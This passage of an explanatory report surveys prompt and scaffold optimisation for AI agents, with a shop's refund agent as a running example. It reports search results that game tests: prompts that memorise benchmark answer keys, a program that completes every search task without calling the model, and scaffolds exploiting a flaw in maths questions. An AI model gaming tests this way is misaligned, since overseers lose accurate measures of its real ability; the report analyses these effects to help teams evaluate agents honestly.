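1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on a few training tasks.
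2. Give a language model the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and written feedback, and ask it to diagnose the failures and revise the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, score it on a larger validation set and add it to the pool.

For the shoe return, the feedback might be "refunded before the customer agreed". The revised prompt might instruct the agent to state the item and the amount, then wait for the customer to agree. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

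In step 1, GEPA picks from the prompts that do best on at least one validation task, favouring those that do so on many. A prompt that handles late returns well can therefore stay in the pool even if it does badly on orders with two pairs. On four sets of tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

Across six sets of tasks, mostly question answering and instruction following, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points with Qwen3 8B and by 12.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per set, most of them for validation. With Qwen3 8B, GRPO gained 3.7 points using 24,000 attempts per set, although it beat GEPA on one set of competition maths problems.

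The gains on tool-using agents vary more. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) reports that GEPA raised scores on held-out website tasks by about 6 points, and that the paper's own variant raised them by 10 to 11. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on the prompt of a second model that reviews tool calls. Two BFCL scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points, but the prompt became about 4.5 times as long, which adds to the cost of every review. The case closest to the shop's is a customer-support agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026). Neither GEPA nor a simpler optimiser found a better prompt than the original, and their changes kept disrupting the agent's tool-calling loop.

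A prompt may also work well only on the model it was tuned on. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points, but in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop should therefore retest its prompt whenever it changes models.

### What the search memorises

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt that grew from 5 lines to 195. Much of the new text named particular benchmark tasks, with the exact file paths and error messages to expect.

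In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the prompt optimiser GEPA with 24 training and 24 validation tasks. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were a memorised answer key. The score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks, from 0.672 to 0.874, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about topics not used in the search, from 0.702 to 0.781.

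Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set with a noisy judge, which is the error in the ten-agent example. The answer key does not seem to have inflated the validation score, because the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks and the key earned no extra reward even on the exact questions it answered. Lumer and colleagues also found that the feedback had to be specific. When they replaced separate comments on each aspect of the citations with a single number, the resulting prompts did worse than the original on new topics.

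### Searching over whole scaffolds

Other methods rewrite the program around the model as well as the prompt. According to Ursekar and colleagues, ADAS searches over agent designs written as code, and AFlow runs a tree search over workflows written as code. Two successors search over complete scaffolds. *Meta-Harness* (2026) has a coding agent read the code, scores and trajectories of earlier versions and write the next one. *HarnessFlow* (2026) arranges the versions in a tree and selects which branch to develop further.

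These searches help most when the starting scaffold is poor. On command-line tasks, Ursekar and colleagues found that searches starting from a simple scaffold, which scored 24.1%, gained about 10 points, or 13.2% of the gap to a perfect score. Searches starting from OpenCode, which scored 38.0%, gained about 1 point, or 1.9% of the gap. Search can also make a cheap model good enough for a narrow job. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a new scaffold brought a small model from 75% to a large model's level on a budget-approval task, at 8% of the cost.

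In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for better scaffolds on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose among them on 10 others and tested the chosen ones on a further 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. On unfamiliar video games with detailed feedback, search raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent adapted its scaffold to each game as it played, so this result doesn't show that the changes would help on other games.

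Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain from a search into three parts. Suppose a search raises the score of the shop's agent from 60% to 80%. If the old scaffold scores 64% with as many model calls as the new one, extra computation accounts for 4 of the 20 points. If the new scaffold falls to 70% without a rule that exploits the test, such as "when in doubt, refund the boots", overfitting accounts for another 10. The remaining 6 may be real improvement.

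In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. These shares varied widely between benchmarks. In a simulated household game, one search produced a 503-line program that completed every task used in the search without ever calling the language model. On software repair, most of the gain remained after subtracting the effects of overfitting and extra computation. However, two of the scaffolds whose entire gain remained still did worse than the originals on new tasks, so the remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement.

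New tasks don't expose a shortcut if they share the flaw it exploits. One set of maths questions often included an answer option saying that a stronger result could be proved, and in the search set this option was always correct when it appeared. One evolved scaffold got all 53 test questions with that option right, but only 22 of the other 71. The shop's test set should therefore have not only new order numbers but also other products, other kinds of request and cases where the more expensive pair is the wrong one. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes a similar precaution during the search by drawing each batch of tasks from five benchmarks in different fields.

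### Several attempts and a verifier

A simpler way to use extra computation is to make several attempts and have a verifier pick one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. When the model judged its own attempts, the average success rate rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Selecting with the benchmark's own tests raised it from 67.6% to 82.0%, but the 82.0% is pass@5, because the same tests chose the attempt and scored it. A team without such tests should expect a gain closer to the first, for about five times the cost.

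The verifier's errors limit what more attempts can achieve. Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, and let the verifier accept a correct attempt with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If the shop keeps trying until the verifier accepts, the accepted attempt is correct with probability

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, this is 82%, however many attempts the shop allows. A stricter verifier with $b = 0.05$ would raise it to 96%.

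All of this assumes that the shop can discard the other attempts. That was possible in the Terminal-Bench experiment because each attempt ran in a fresh copy of the environment. In the shop's live system, every attempt that reaches `issue_refund` pays out money. Five correct attempts at the shoe return would send the customer $700 for a $140 pair of boots, and picking the best transcript afterwards wouldn't recover the money. The attempts would also interfere with one another, since the second would find the boots already refunded, and the customer would have to answer the same question five times.

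The shop can still use a verifier before the agent issues a refund. The agent asks the customer once and drafts several possible refund calls without running them, then the verifier picks one to execute. Each refund should also carry a unique request number that the payment system checks, so that a retry after a timeout can't pay the customer twice.

### From test scores to real use

Direct evidence on whether benchmark rankings predict results in real use seems scarce, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The τ-bench experiments with real people showed that tests with simulated users can misestimate an agent's success, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs showed that agents with the same score can do different amounts of damage. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a scaffold that had been improved using three system-optimisation tasks also helped on similar tasks and with another model,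 but brought no clear gain on unrelated work. A benchmark is therefore probably most informative when its tasks closely resemble the team's own.

In the trial on real returns, the agent can start by drafting each refund for a member of staff to approve. The shop can then assign a small random share of returns to the new agent and compare it with the current one on completed returns, disputed refunds, handovers to staff and cost. Random assignment matters because staff might otherwise send the new agent only the easy cases.

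Comparing agents on rare errors takes a much longer trial than comparing them on common ones. With equal groups and the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection, it takes about 350 returns per agent to distinguish a 70% completion rate from a 60% rate, and about 2,300 to distinguish a 2% rate of disputed refunds from a 1% rate. The shop should therefore decide in advance which errors, such as a refund to a stranger's card, will stop the trial after a single case.
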